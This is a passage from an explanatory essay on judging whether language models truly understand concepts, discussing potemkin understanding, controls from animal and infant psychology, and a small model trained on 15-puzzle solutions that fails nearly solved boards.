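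The rule a model states can also change from one run to the next. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same class every time on only 54% to 56% of them. A model may therefore explain a correct answer well in one run and badly in the next. The rules matched the models' grids in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, which makes the rules useful evidence but doesn't prove that the models used them to produce the grids.

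### Potemkin understanding

Examiners routinely infer understanding from a few answers, and with people this mostly works. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask what would justify doing the same with models. They argue that exams work because people misunderstand ideas in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku they write, so a question or two will expose it.

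They express this in terms of interpretations. Let X be the set of all definitions and examples that are relevant to a concept. An interpretation, f, labels each of them as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can hold. A keystone, S, is a minimal set of questions for which this is true:

If f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

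No person could answer every keystone question correctly and still misunderstand the concept. If models can misunderstand concepts only in the ways people do, the same questions will test their understanding too. But a model might define a haiku correctly and then accept poems that no person who could give that definition would accept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Potemkin is said to have built. In their opening example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

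Seven models had to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, with the definitions used as keystones. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. For those concepts, they then had to say whether examples were valid, write their own examples, and edit examples to fit or not fit the concept.

| Task after a correct definition | Reported "potemkin rate" | Share of answers that were wrong |
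|---|---|---|
| Classify examples | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers doubled the error rate to get the classification rate, so that guessing would score 1. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, halves all three rates to undo the doubling, but the researchers had doubled only the classification rate.

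The post makes a better objection to the choice of keystones. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't prove understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this by also requiring some correct classifications. Models that met this requirement were only slightly more likely to answer ten more questions correctly. But even a model with 90% accuracy would usually get at least one of the ten wrong.

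Mancoridis and colleagues also didn't give the tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly, though they give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. Some labels may be open to dispute too, since the psychology examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. According to the LessWrong post, the results are still some evidence that models generalise badly, and people probably wouldn't do as poorly.

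A deeper problem with the formal definition is that it leaves no room for slips, which are what the distinction between competence and performance is about. It treats an interpretation as a fixed rule, so a poet who knows what a haiku is but miscounts one syllable has, strictly, the wrong interpretation.

Two further experiments tested whether models contradict themselves. In one, a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged which it was. Halving the scaled scores gives self-disagreement rates of about 32% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for o3-mini.

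In the other test, models wrote new questions related to exam questions they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. They also graded answers that they had made slightly wrong on purpose. The average score was 0.62, which means the models gave a wrong verdict about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because a model may also approve its own mistakes. That holds only if every wrong verdict comes from misunderstanding the concept. In their example, Claude correctly worked out that the great-grandchildren of two brothers are third cousins, then rejected its own answer. Many people who know what a cousin is would also lose count of the generations. A model that approved every answer would score 1 on this test, so a high score can also mean that the model is a lenient grader.

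### Controls from the study of animals and infants

Psychologists who study animals and infants can't rely on their subjects to describe their own thinking, so they have learned to test other explanations for the behavior they see. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that AI researchers should do the same. Exams for people are based on the assumption that someone with one skill also has similar ones. In *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell (2026) says this often holds for people but fails for AI.

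Clever Hans, a horse in Germany, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official inquiry decided that his abilities were real, partly because he could answer when his trainer was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with questioners who didn't know the answer, and with questioners whose faces were hidden. Hans failed in both cases. He had been reading people's expressions to tell when to stop tapping. More arithmetic questions with that cue present would only have made him look cleverer. Language models had a similar weakness when their choice between walking and driving depended more on the distance than on whether the trip required the car.

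Controls can also be wrong, so one experiment is rarely enough. In 2007 a study found that infants preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 other researchers noticed that the climbing puppet bounced only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the pushing scene, infants preferred the puppet that pushed. One of the original researchers replied in 2015 that changes to the scenes had made the climber's goal unclear. In 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

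Mitchell thinks AI research has too little of this back-and-forth, and blames conferences that treat replication as unoriginal. Mitchell has a point, but the disputes over GSM-Symbolic and the Tower of Hanoi followed much the same course and took far less than 17 years. Models are also easier to test than infants. They don't get tired, a new conversation removes the memory of earlier questions, and an evaluator can run thousands of variants. The hard part is thinking of the right alternative explanation, as Pfungst did.

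Such controls can also show that a subject has an ability it seemed to lack. Infants under about nine months don't search for hidden objects, so Jean Piaget concluded that they don't know the objects still exist. Later researchers argued that infants do know, but forget or can't coordinate the search.

### A model that fails only the easy puzzles

Researchers rarely know exactly what data a commercial model was trained on. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a small language model from scratch using only solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order.

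Bhatia wrote each solution as a sentence. The first 16 tokens give the starting board, each later token names the tile that moves, and a full stop marks the end. The training text came from a program that solved a million randomly scrambled boards. The model learned to predict the next token, which amounts to choosing the next move.

On 3,000 new boards, the model matched the program's solution 2,996 times. Of the other four, it solved two by a different route and failed two, for a success rate of 99.9%. Guessing can't explain this, since one solution may take 88 moves, and neither can memorizing whole boards, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements.

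Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from being solved. The model made a few wrong moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It also failed when the board was already solved and it only had to write a full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so asking again would rarely have helped.

This happened because of the training boards. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million of them would probably include none. The model's training still included positions one move from the end, because every solution passes through one, but only after a long series of moves. The model could therefore finish a solution it had already begun, but couldn't start from a board that was nearly solved.

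This result is hard to reconcile with either argument. The model's success on new boards shows that it had learned a real method, even though it failed on the easiest one. But its nearly 3,000 successes didn't show that it could solve the puzzle in general. The failure is also hard to explain as a performance problem, since no outside obstacle, such as a length limit, stopped the model from making one move.

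Bhatia's experiment shows that a model can solve nearly all hard problems and still fail every easy one, and that a gap in the training data is enough to cause this. But the experiment used a small model trained on only one kind of text, so it can't show why a large commercial model miscounts mugs. Commercial models are trained on far more varied material, including easy questions. Evaluators can look for gaps in training data by testing questions that are easy for people but that few people would write down.

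### What users can conclude on either view

Someone can decide whether to use a model without settling what understanding is. If a model gets 95% of a random sample of exam questions right, it should get about 95% of other questions drawn in the same way. Mancoridis and colleagues accept this even for models with potemkin understanding. But the prediction covers only the kinds of questions the evaluator sampled. Bhatia's model, for example, would be excellent on scrambled boards but poor on nearly finished ones. A firm that wants a model to sort insurance claims should therefore test it on sorting claims, even if it explains the rules well.

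Knowing whether a model failed because it lacks an ability or because something got in the way mainly helps users decide what to try next. If a model reads a table badly as an image, giving it the same table as text may help, and the user benefits from any improvement whatever the reason. Until someone has tested the change, though, users should plan for the current failure rate, because a hidden ability doesn't correct a wrong answer already sent to a customer. A hidden ability is useful only where something, such as a programmer's automatic tests, can pick out the right attempts.

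Human mistakes don't excuse a model's. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that nobody should want an advanced AI that forgets to "carry the one" just because people sometimes do. Avoiding such mistakes is a reasonable goal for developers, but a business choosing today has to compare the model with whoever does the job now. A model that makes half as many mistakes as a clerk is an improvement only if its mistakes are no more harmful and no harder to catch.
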